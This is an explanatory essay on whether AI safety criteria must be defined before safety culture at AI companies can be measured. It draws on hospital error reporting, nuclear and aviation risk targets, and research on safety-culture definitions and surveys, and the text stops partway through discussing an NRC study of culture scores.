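# Defining AI Safety Criteria in Order to Measure Safety Culture

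## The terms, and the argument that criteria must come first

Safety culture is the priority an organisation gives to safety, as shown in its shared assumptions, values and everyday practices. Researchers dispute how to define it, but this working definition is enough to begin with. The term comes from nuclear power, and hospitals, airlines and regulators now use it too. Outsiders now want to compare the safety cultures of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). To do that, they first seem to need to establish what "safe" means, both for the systems these companies run today and for those they plan to build.

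That claim rests on a handful of terms from safety engineering. A hospital ward that counts its medication errors can illustrate all of them.

### Hazard, risk and safety criterion

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as two drugs with similar names on the same hospital shelf. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare mix-up between two strengths of morphine can carry much more risk than a common mix-up between two vitamin tablets.

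The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. All products carry some risk, so ISO/IEC consider the public mistaken when, as often happens, it takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Calling something safe therefore requires a view, stated or not, of how much risk is acceptable. That view also varies from one kind of system to another. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, includes a note in its entry *safety* (2023), on electrical energy storage, that intolerable risk needs to be defined case by case.

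A safety criterion is a stated condition that a system must meet to count as acceptably safe, specific enough that two assessors could check it. For example, a hospital could require that in a monthly review of 500 randomly drawn charts, no more than two show a wrong dose and none shows a dose that caused lasting injury. This would be a criterion even if the numbers were unwise, whereas "Patients should get the right drug" is too vague to be one.

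### What a count of errors measures

Managers cannot watch every dose, so they rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something they cannot measure directly. On the ward, the usual proxy is the number of errors that staff report. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after, and a proxy can lack it without anyone noticing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what industrial disasters can teach AI developers, describes a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. It used patients' past health costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but overlooked it in their choice of proxy.

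Error reports have a different weakness. The number of reports equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose one ward makes 200 errors in a year and reports 10% of them, while another makes 100 and reports 60%. The first files 20 reports and the second files 60, so the second looks three times worse even though it made half as many errors.

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, ran into this problem in the early 1990s. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer medication errors, but found that they had more. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made the pattern slightly stronger. Another researcher, who had seen neither the teamwork survey nor the error counts, then interviewed nurses and watched the units at work. This researcher found that the units differed widely in how willing people were to talk about mistakes. Harvard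 Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes the range across eight units, from managers who made nurses feel like naughty children to managers who discussed their own mistakes with staff. The better teams probably hid fewer errors, though eight units are too few to prove it.

A much larger study weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million incident reports from acute hospitals in England. In 2011, a hospital trust's reporting rate had almost no correlation (−0.01) with its death rate, adjusted for the condition of its patients. Reporting was higher where staff said their trust encouraged it (0.26) and lower where they said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). English regulators were using reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals were, and Howell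 and colleagues advised against it. The correlations with staff attitudes are also weak, so the reporting rate is hardly a good measure of openness either.

Reports can also rise for reasons that have little to do with care or candour. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an increase after an emergency department introduced a better reporting tool, but could not determine how much came from the tool and how much from a change in culture. An independent search for errors helps because it gives an estimate of how many errors occur, and so of the share that staff report. That share can be tiny. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers detected about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported.

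Safety measures can also be divided into leading indicators, which track conditions that people think precede harm, and lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines the terms a little differently for chemical plants. In HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a leading indicator is a routine check that staff carry out key actions as intended. In a hospital, that could be the share of high-risk injections that a second nurse has checked. A lagging indicator shows that a desired outcome has failed. HSE includes near misses here because they reveal a broken safeguard even when nobody is harmed. Hospitals tend to treat near misses as early warnings. As *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains, this assumes that many near misses precede each serious event and share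 its causes.

### The criteria-first argument

HSE tell companies to choose their indicators in a fixed order. A company first works out what can go wrong. It then lists its safeguards, writes down the outcome that each should deliver and sets a lagging indicator for it. Only after that does it pick leading indicators and set tolerances for them. The criteria-first argument applies the same order to culture:

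1. Safety culture is the priority an organisation gives to safety.
2. To measure it, an assessor must tell practices that serve safety from practices that only look careful.
3. To tell them apart, the assessor must know what safety requires: which harms count, and how much risk of each is tolerable.
4. AI has no agreed account of this, least of all for systems that nobody has built yet.
5. A culture score for an AI company therefore lacks an anchor. If two assessors disagree about the score, they have no common standard by which to settle the matter.

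The oil company BP illustrates the second and third steps. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) discusses the report of the Baker panel, which examined BP's American refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion. One of the panel's main findings was that companies should not use indicators of personal safety, which concerns injuries from accidents such as slips and falls, to measure process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks. A company can care sincerely about safety and steadily improve its injury figures while its risk of an explosion grows. An assessor who had not first asked which hazards mattered at a refinery would have measured the wrong kind of safety.

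The fourth step has two parts, because a criterion needs both a list of harms and a tolerance for each. People who work on AI disagree about which harms to list. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They oppose both centring it on catastrophic risks from future systems and treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Kroll and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, reject questions about the risks of hypothetical future inventions, which they think distract from systems already in use. Published research is no more united. A review of peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, found a great variety of risks, with only a very small fraction of the work explicitly about human extinction.

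There is even less guidance on tolerances. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that society has not accepted any level of AI risk as tolerable, and that "safety" means different things in different AI communities. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, call safety relatively well defined and measurable in aerospace and medicine but "abstract" in AI. Assessors still score AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives xAI 50% for risk culture based on its published policy.

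The third step is the easiest to attack, since it may require more than an assessor needs. The nurses on a ward have probably never agreed on a tolerable error rate, but they all know that a tenfold overdose is bad, which is enough to see that double-checking serves safety. On this view, an assessor can start with a rough list of harms and set tolerances later. A defender of the argument can reply that in AI a single practice may reduce one harm and increase another. Publishing a model in full lets outsiders find its faults but also spreads any dangerous abilities it has. Whether openness is a sign of good safety culture then depends on how much weight each harm deserves, and people disagree about that.

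### Manheim's proposal of 2023

Much of this discussion goes back to David Manheim's 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. Manheim asks how an industry could build such a culture, and the numbered argument applies the same reasoning to measuring one. Manheim puts culture first because the value of other safeguards depends on it. Audits and standards help people who care about safety, but people who don't care treat them as box-ticking or cheat, as car makers have done on emissions tests.

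Manheim thinks AI is poorly suited to this kind of culture, first because a safety culture usually requires people to agree about the risks, and in AI they do not. People also focus on dangers that they meet constantly or that could hurt them personally, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on others. Routines such as checklists and drills sustain safety culture in other fields, but they deal with current hazards, and most AI risks do not lend themselves to a checklist.

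Manheim also traces AI companies' habits to academia and start-ups. They inherit a norm of openness from academia, and a tradition in which few researchers consider the risks of their own work. Their taste for speed comes from start-ups. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and Manheim adds that AI companies neither put safety ahead of profit nor hire people who care about safety culture. Airlines and nuclear operators, by contrast, know that a safety problem halts their operations.

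How far the point about distance holds depends on which harms one counts. Einarsson and colleagues list many that have already happened, including crashes of self-driving cars and a hiring system that learned to discriminate against women. Developers could build routines around such harms, much as a hospital ward does around injections. Manheim's description fits rare catastrophes far better. The lack of agreement about risks therefore also determines how serious the other obstacles are.

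The remedies Manheim suggests are methods for identifying future risks, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), and audits. Audits are most useful once a company already prioritizes safety, though in the near term they might at least make a lack of safety common knowledge. Even for that, an auditor needs a standard to compare the company against.

### The rival view

Others hold that an assessor can measure habits such as reporting, questioning and learning before anyone agrees on outcomes. Their model is the high-reliability organisation, a term for bodies such as air traffic control centres that run dangerous operations with very few disasters. Staff in these organisations treat small anomalies as information about the whole system and expect to find faults that nobody has yet listed. *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among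 Emergency Nurses* argues that error-free work in an emergency department is unrealistic, but that managers can strengthen the capacity to detect, report and learn from errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar habits to AI researchers, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to simplify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies look beyond written policies and judge whether the culture actively seeks out hidden faults before they cause incidents. If anything, uncertainty about the harms makes such habits more valuable, because people who do not know what will go wrong depend on noticing it early. A commenter on the forum post *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies* expected most lessons from aviation and medicine not to transfer to AI, but made an exception for reporting.

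Hospital studies conflict on whether such habits go with less harm. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of psychological safety, the belief that one can speak candidly at work without punishment. Five found a significant link with patient safety, but the link was not consistent. In two of those five, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the reverse of what Edmondson saw. Another review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, also found that four of six studies tied positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. Montgomery and colleagues drew no clear conclusion, because a reported problem can be a sign of high or low psychological safety. Supporters of the rival view can fairly reply that this counts against using error reports as a proxy,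 and that an assessor should observe the habits directly, as Edmondson's colleague did.

Kroll and colleagues favour reporting and questioning, but they add that permission to raise a concern is not enough to prevent the feared outcome. The organisation must also have agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Engineers define the losses they want to avoid, such as downtime and lost data, and managers commit in advance to an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, delaying the launch of new features becomes acceptable despite the cost, and managers who override the rule have to account for it afterwards. The rule has force because managers committed to a threshold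 first, which supports the argument that criteria must come first. But the threshold covers one narrow loss, and the engineers could set it without agreeing on what makes an internet service safe.

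## How safety culture was defined after Chernobyl, and why the definition is disputed

Nuclear plants had operating limits long before anyone talked about their safety culture. For *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey searched newspapers and journals and found no use of the phrase "safety culture" before 1980. None of the thousands of articles about the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania mentioned the plant's safety culture. The phrase reached the press in December 1984, after the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, when a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and people stopped using the term to compare countries.

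Safety professionals took up the phrase "safety culture" after Chernobyl. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on the reactor explosion there. In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell trace decades of debate to the words "inadequate safety culture" in the report's summary. Those words might cover an episode that Kroll and colleagues describe, in which a planned safety test was delayed for many hours because nearby factories needed the reactor's power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising the hazard the delay had created.

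### The INSAG-4 definition

INSAG did not define the term until its fourth report, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991). According to its foreword, the meaning had until then been open to interpretation. The report defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

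INSAG chose these words to cover both attitudes and structures. The "characteristics" of organisations include structures such as reporting lines, staffing, budgets and units that check safety independently of production. "Attention" comes closest to something an outsider could observe, for instance in the agenda of a board meeting or the time a plant takes to repair a fault. Whether safety is an "overriding priority" becomes visible only when it competes with something else, such as output.

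The last phrase, "warranted by their significance", sets a standard rather than describing an attitude or a structure, but the definition doesn't specify that standard. Silbey quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and considered determining significance in particular contexts to be the crux of the problem. Nuclear staff at least have technical guidance for this. INSAG expected them to understand their plant's operating limits and to consult analyses of how likely various faults are to end in an accident. The best-known definition of safety culture therefore relies on safety criteria that engineers had worked out separately, much as the criteria-first argument would predict.

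Because attitudes are hard to see, INSAG proposed to infer them from visible signs. An appendix lists more than 140 questions. An assessor could answer some from records, such as whether annual appraisals have a section on attitude to safety. Others require a conversation, such as what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. INSAG intended the questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. It also foresaw that everyone in the industry would respond, "But this is what we do already". INSAG thought procedures were not enough, because staff can follow them without thinking about what might go wrong. Seven years later, IAEA (1998) conceded that nobody had yet adequately summarised how to apply the idea in practice.

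### Schein's layers and Reason's four parts

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided organisational culture into three layers. Artifacts are what a visitor can see or hear, such as how people dress, how they settle conflicts and who gets promoted. Espoused values are those the organisation professes in its mission statements and policies. Shared assumptions lie beneath both, and members take them so much for granted that they rarely put them into words. These assumptions can affect safety even when they are not about safety. For example, engineers who believe that good engineers solve their own problems could leave a hazard unreported for years.

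Schein, as quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, identifies the assumptions by looking for conflicts between the two outer layers and asking what drives them. Suppose a company's policy lets any worker stop a job, but nobody has done so in ten years. Every job may have been safe, or workers may assume that stopping one would end their career. Schein was wary of inferring culture directly from behaviour, since people may act alike only because they face the same situation.

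James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, described a safety culture by what it does. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of advice to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the four parts of his description. In a reporting culture, people speak up about incidents, including their own mistakes. In a just culture, they can do so without being punished for unintentional errors. A learning culture uses their reports, and a flexible culture changes procedures that cause errors or fail to prevent them. Regulators have largely followed Reason, partly because it is easier to inspect what an organisation has and does than what its members assume.

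### One delayed launch under three definitions

Suppose an engineer at a rocket company stops a countdown because the company has never tested its seals at such a low temperature. Company rules let the engineer do this. The launch is delayed by five days, and the director thanks the engineer in front of the whole staff. A review recommends a minimum launch temperature, but a year later the rules still don't include one. Staff then tell an interviewer they believe the delay caused the director no trouble, because the satellite's owner had already asked for more time, and that anyone who held up an urgent launch would regret it.

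Under INSAG-4, this looks like good safety culture. A safety issue took priority over the schedule, and the director met the standard in one of INSAG's questions by using a delayed startup to show staff that safety comes first. The result is mixed on Reason's four parts, because the engineer spoke up without being punished and the company studied the event, but it did not change its rules. On Schein's account, the stopped countdown is an artifact and the director's thanks express an espoused value. The underlying assumption is that safety comes first only when it requires little sacrifice, so an assessor would conclude that safety has a low priority.

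The three definitions also depend on a safety criterion to different degrees. INSAG's depends on it most, because someone has to decide whether untested seals warrant a five-day delay. An assessor who follows Reason can credit the engineer for making a report even if the seals would have held. Schein's method can uncover the assumption without a criterion, but the assessor needs at least a rough idea of harm to call the assumption bad.

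### Where the definitions part

Many more definitions exist. Silbey cites a 2002 summary that drew on dozens of uses of the term. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, reprints a 2000 review that lists 16 studies of safety culture or climate. Four of the studies do not state how culture is supposed to affect anything. Few researchers had tested whether their measures had construct validity or predicted accidents. Most had checked only face validity, meaning that the questions looked reasonable.

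Researchers disagree about what culture consists of. Some mean observable practices, others mean conscious attitudes, and Schein meant unconscious assumptions. The definition they choose largely determines the assessment method, because an assessor can watch practices and ask about attitudes but has to infer assumptions.

Researchers also disagree about whether "safety culture" is a term of praise. Anthropologists try to describe cultures without grading them, but safety is not a neutral idea, and Guldenmund calls the combination an unhappy but prolific marriage. INSAG-4 and Reason describe an ideal that an organisation either attains or lacks, while other researchers rank organisations by maturity. In the anthropologists' sense, even a reckless company has a safety culture. The working definition of safety culture as the priority given to safety, which National Academies also put at the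 core of the concept, suits both camps because that priority can be high or low.

Researchers also disagree about whose culture a score describes. Guldenmund recounts a 1979 study of US Navy ships that tested whether individual sailors' answers could be averaged. Averages made sense for a division whose members did similar work, such as navigation or maintenance, but not for a whole department or ship. A single score for a company may likewise average over groups that have little in common.

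Researchers define safety culture by listing its parts, and the lists differ. Astronomers once defined planets by listing the known ones, then replaced the list with three rules, which Pluto does not meet. Sherratt and colleagues, who study the construction industry, doubt that anyone can find such rules for safety culture, because its supposed parts include terms as vague as "commitment". They propose dropping the concept and studying the parts separately. One study they discuss did something close to this by recording whether companies had six things, including a health and safety policy, safety training and an outside certificate. Companies that had them had better safety records. Sherratt and colleagues welcome the result but question whether the existence of policies alone reveals a culture.

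### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say about safety at their workplace at one moment. Griffin and Curcuruto describe it as shared perceptions. In the 1970s researchers used "climate" for the whole character of an organisation. In the 1980s they began to use "culture" for this and "climate" only for attitudes. The terms also come from different disciplines, with social psychologists measuring climate through questionnaires and anthropologists studying culture through long observation. Guldenmund places climate in the middle layer of Schein's model of culture, as an expression of the assumptions in the layer below.

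A questionnaire measures only this layer because people can report only what they notice. Members of a group seldom notice their own assumptions until they meet a group that does things differently. Silbey describes an oil field on the Californian coast where pipes leaked for 38 years. The leak was so constant that people there considered it routine, and no agency had a category for slow, continuous damage. If a researcher had asked the workers whether they reported hazards, they could have sincerely said yes.

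In 2023 the FAA's aviation safety office surveyed its staff on ten traits of safety culture that the IAEA had published. To keep the survey short, it gave each person only 20 of more than 80 questions, and the average respondent finished in under eight minutes. Officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. But only 37% had replied, and people who fear retribution may be less willing to answer their employer's questions, even anonymously. According to the National Academies, such surveys can show only the surface of a culture at one moment.

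### Silbey's objection

Silbey thinks that most research on safety culture misunderstands what culture is, a problem that a better questionnaire would not fix. Many psychologists and managers treat culture as a set of attitudes that causes safe behaviour, while writers on high-reliability organisations treat it as something that good organisational design can produce. Both approaches make culture a tool for reducing accidents. Sociologists and anthropologists instead see culture as emerging from what people do every day and shaping it in turn. In their view, culture is the context in which people make sense of events and has no separate power to cause them, so managers cannot adjust it and expect a predictable drop in accidents.

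Silbey adds that the high-reliability theory is hard to refute, because when an organisation with all the recommended features has an accident, the theory's defenders blame poor management or revise what they mean by reliability. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident. Declassified files revealed repeated near misses, from which the military had learned little because rival groups hid information from one another. The air force also kept armed bombers in the air as a backup in case of attack, but this supposed safeguard created a danger of its own. In 1968 one of the bombers crashed in Greenland with four nuclear bombs on board.

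Silbey also objects that advocates of safety culture write as though everyone in an organisation shared the same interests, and say almost nothing about power. The people who know most about a hazard often rank too low for their superiors to believe them. Assessors tend to examine the attitudes of these same people, who are then held responsible for accidents. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes of the Texas City explosion. The Baker panel traced the fatigue to management, which had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. A survey of workers' alertness would have detected the fatigue but not management's decision to rely on overtime.

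In Silbey's view, industry had become safer through outside pressure from unions, regulators, insurers and courts, each with its own reasons to prevent accidents. Talk of safety culture spread as that pressure weakened from the 1980s on. Silbey does not claim that one caused the other, and the evidence for a link is thin. The number of articles mentioning safety culture rose from 570 in the 1990s to more than 2,250 between 2000 and 2007, but that rise could have many explanations. The point about power does not depend on this history.

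Silbey also criticises system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how the parts of an organisation interact. In 2006 Nancy Leveson and colleagues proposed continuously comparing how an organisation behaves with how its designers intended it to, and correcting the difference. Silbey replies that people remake an organisation with everything they do, so no model of it can be complete. But Leveson does take structure into account. In her later account of the Japanese nuclear regulator before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which the National Academies draw on, she describes complacency but also a lack of independence from the industry, too few staff and too little expertise.

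### Culture as permission

Kroll and colleagues apply Silbey's argument to AI. They warn that engineers tend to think of culture as something they can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people can take, understand and regard as legitimate, but does not perform those actions. Culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if managers have committed in advance to accept the consequences, as with an error budget.

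Kroll and colleagues give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as their extreme case. A few engineers warned repeatedly that launching below the temperature range the rockets were designed for would raise the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Experiments have also found that appointing a team member to play devil's advocate has limited effects when the others know the dissent is a formality. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions.

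Kroll and colleagues argue that responsibility is pushed downwards in AI too. Citing Roel Dobbe, who writes on system safety and AI, they say many current safety methods leave front-line developers or customers responsible for safety. Like Silbey, they would have an assessor look at people higher in the hierarchy. Their argument still leaves an assessor much to examine, such as whether a critic at an AI company has seen the test results and whether managers have ever postponed a release on that critic's advice. They also grant that some team training substantially improves safety by helping crews overcome barriers of rank, so deliberate efforts to change how people work together can evidently succeed, even if nobody can install an entire culture.

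### The reply from people who assess culture

Some people assess safety culture in order to improve it. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) quotes an early statement of this aim, from 1989, which was to identify what makes a safety culture good so that managers can improve the one they have. The IAEA still takes this approach, and has published a model that organisations can use to set goals, make changes and measure their progress (World Nuclear News, *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*).

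The more careful assessors accept much of the criticism of questionnaires. The National Academies repeat an earlier judgement that the numbers from a survey are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". The main benefit lies in the conversations that follow. A 2022 survey found that FAA safety staff saw their office as more passive and defensive than senior managers wanted, so the FAA held focus groups to find out more. An assessor who works this way needs only a result that gets people talking about how they handle safety, not a precise measurement of culture.

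Guldenmund suggests that managers can change a culture indirectly, by altering some working conditions and showing repeatedly that the change makes work safer, so that staff gradually adjust their beliefs. Guldenmund also advises researchers to study a company together with its members, who will then be more willing to act on the findings, but presents this as an unproven working hypothesis.

This reply is persuasive for an organisation that wants to improve. It is a weaker answer to Silbey's point about power, because senior managers decide whether to act on the conversations. It also gives outsiders, such as regulators, little basis for comparing companies. Focus groups at different companies do not produce comparable results, and people may speak less openly once they know that a ranking depends on what they say.

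## Measuring safety culture in nuclear power and at Boeing

Unlike AI, nuclear power and aviation have numerical criteria for acceptable risk. If an industry must define safety criteria before it can measure its safety culture, assessors in these two industries should find culture easier to measure than in AI, and their methods should make some use of those criteria.

### The nuclear safety goals

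American reactors ran for decades without such a number. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it, and early regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of safeguards. They did not directly address how safe was safe enough, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until 1975 they had no method for calculating a reactor's risk.

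After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactors called for numerical goals, and it proposed a trial set the next year. The NRC tested its own version for two years from 1983 and issued a final policy in August 1986. Under this policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. The risk to society should be no greater than, or at least comparable to, that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

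- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Both objectives limit the risk from a reactor to a thousandth of a risk that people already live with. If five in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, reactor accidents may add five in ten million. The NRC chose this ratio because it expected that people living nearby would then have no special concern about the plant. This is a judgement about what people will tolerate, which no engineering calculation could have produced. The result also depends on the distances used. The 1983 version averaged cancer risk over 50 miles, which would have lowered the average by including many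 people with little exposure.

Deaths are hard to predict because they depend on things like the weather and how quickly people evacuate. Damage to the reactor's core is easier to calculate. In the 1983 version, the NRC wanted a reactor's yearly chance of melting much of its core to stay, in normal cases, below 1 in 10,000. It left this figure out of the 1986 policy, but in 1990 accepted the same figure for core damage as a "very useful" benchmark for judging its rules on accident prevention.

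Engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment to compare a plant with the benchmark. They list the events that could start an accident, trace which safeguards would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in 20 years. If its backup generators fail in 1 of 100 outages, and operators then fail to restore power soon enough in 1 of 10 of those cases, this sequence damages the core once in 20,000 years, which is half the frequency the benchmark allows. The advisory committee supported a principle that no single issue should take up more than about a tenth of an objective, so the plant would probably need another safeguard.

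A single plant's operating history is too short to confirm such a calculation. Even 100 reactors that exactly met the benchmark would together average only one damaged core per century. Confidence in the result therefore depends heavily on what engineers include in the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plants' calculations covered damage to the core but left out the used fuel in storage pools. It also complained that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. Without such standards, a lower figure at one plant might reflect more optimistic assumptions rather than a safer reactor.

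The calculations also describe a plant's design better than they describe how people run it. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for a separate objective for how well a plant is operated, and acknowledged that nobody had developed one. According to the NRC history, the commissioners agreed in 1990 that good operation was vital but thought it could not be quantified like the other objectives. So the best-known criterion in nuclear safety largely leaves out what a culture assessment is meant to measure.

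The goals are not legal requirements either. The NRC later told its staff to state in the policy that they are "goals" and not limits, and it declined to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal. Proposals for AI sometimes miss the distinction between goals and requirements. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuclear figures as levels that plants must meet, and suggests that AI regulators set thresholds too. One of its examples is a probability of one in 100,000 that biological weapons made with the help of AI lead to a major global security risk. The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and an assessor could not check it as written because it has no time period.

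### The aviation target

Aviation's best-known number is the limit on catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems, which typically destroy the aircraft. American and European certification guidance accepts each such failure only if manufacturers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from the historical record, in which large aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. They had no count to support the figure of 100, which the European guidance calls arbitrary.

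Manufacturers cannot test-fly an aircraft for a billion hours, so they estimate the risk of catastrophic failure by combining the failure rates of individual components, much as nuclear engineers do. The estimate can be wrong if their list of catastrophic failures is incomplete or if they misjudge how pilots will respond.

### Which came first

In both industries the numbers came before the formal measurement of safety culture. The aviation figure was in American guidance by the 1980s. The NRC adopted its goals in the same year that INSAG blamed Chernobyl on safety culture, five years before INSAG defined the term. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American industry's own safety body, issued principles for a strong safety culture in 2004. The NRC issued a policy statement in June 2011, and INPO published *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2012. The NRC's statement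 has even less force than its safety goals. It tells plant owners that a positive culture is important but does not require them to have one, as Lochbaum (2014) complains in *NRC and Safety Culture*.

This order fits the criteria-first argument but is weak evidence for it. In 1980, before the safety goals existed, an NRC inquiry had already concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were management problems. The evidence would be stronger if the people who measure culture relied on the numbers, but for the most part they do not.

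### How assessors examine a plant's culture

Assessors usually start from a list of traits. The IAEA published a list of ten in 2020, closely based on an earlier NRC list. The ten traits are leader responsibility, individual responsibility, problem identification and resolution, decision making, work planning, continuous learning, raising concerns, communications, a work environment of trust and respect, and a questioning attitude.

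A full assessment combines a questionnaire with interviews, observation and a review of documents. To assess whether people raise concerns, assessors can use the questionnaire to ask staff how far they agree that they could safely report their own mistakes. In interviews, they can ask what happened to the last person who did. They can also sit in on a planning meeting to see whether anyone challenges the plan, and check records to see how long the plant took to deal with past reports. The methods are most useful when their results conflict. If maintenance staff say they report freely but their department has filed almost no reports in a year, the assessors know where to hold more interviews.

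None of the ten traits mentions a numerical limit, on core damage or anything else, but some depend on a standard. The IAEA expects plants to resolve problems "according to their significance", which resembles the unexplained phrase in INSAG's definition, and expects leaders to support conservative decisions. An assessor needs some engineering knowledge to tell whether a plant does either, but can get it from technical staff and past incidents without knowing the plant's calculated risk.

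Some assessors turn such evidence into a grade using a five-stage maturity ladder: pathological, reactive, bureaucratic, proactive and generative. A bureaucratic organisation collects plenty of safety statistics, but its managers hear little from staff about what might be going wrong. In a proactive organisation, managers discuss near misses with staff, who also help rewrite procedures. The National Academies find the ladder useful for showing how a culture can improve, but caution that it treats a company as having a single culture and that organisations can fall back to earlier stages.

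The NRC's inspectors use a more mechanical method. When they find a fault at a plant, they can tag it with the aspect of the plant's work that contributed most, such as careless control of maintenance jobs. Under the rules in force around 2011, four or more findings with the same tag within 12 months made a theme. The NRC opened a formal issue if it also doubted that the plant was dealing with the theme properly. Because inspectors everywhere follow the same rules, outsiders can compare plants. But the NRC sends extra inspectors to plants that perform badly, and the extra time spent looking may be enough to turn up more faults.

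A regulator may lack the resources to assess every company's safety culture thoroughly. In 2020 the US transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on evaluating airlines' safety cultures. The FAA's safety office decided that surveys, workshops and interviews would take too many resources and too much specialist skill for routine oversight. Instead, its researchers added prompts to the inspectors' existing forms. The National Academies think these prompts may be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture.

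It is unclear how much culture scores mean. According to an earlier review for the NRC, researchers still had to identify reliable indicators. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that at one plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups of staff that the researchers expected to differ.

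### Do plants with better scores perform better?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports the largest test of this relationship in American nuclear power. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant site to complete an online questionnaire. Just under half replied, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the country's 65 sites, an average of 46 per site.

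The questionnaire originally had 110 statements, drawn from INPO, the IAEA, the NRC's inspection programme and published surveys. Staff rated their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. The researchers used half of the responses to see which statements people tended to answer alike, cut the list to 60, and checked the resulting structure on the other half. The final structure had nine factors, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, questioning attitude and training quality.

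An average means little if people's answers have little in common, as with the navy ships that Guldenmund describes. Morrow and colleagues therefore tested whether staff at the same site agreed enough to give the site a stable average. Staff agreed enough on the overall score and on four of the nine factors. The factors overlap heavily. Management commitment, which supplies a third of the statements, has a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, so a plant's overall score measures little beyond what its staff think of management.

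The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with higher culture scores had fewer problems.

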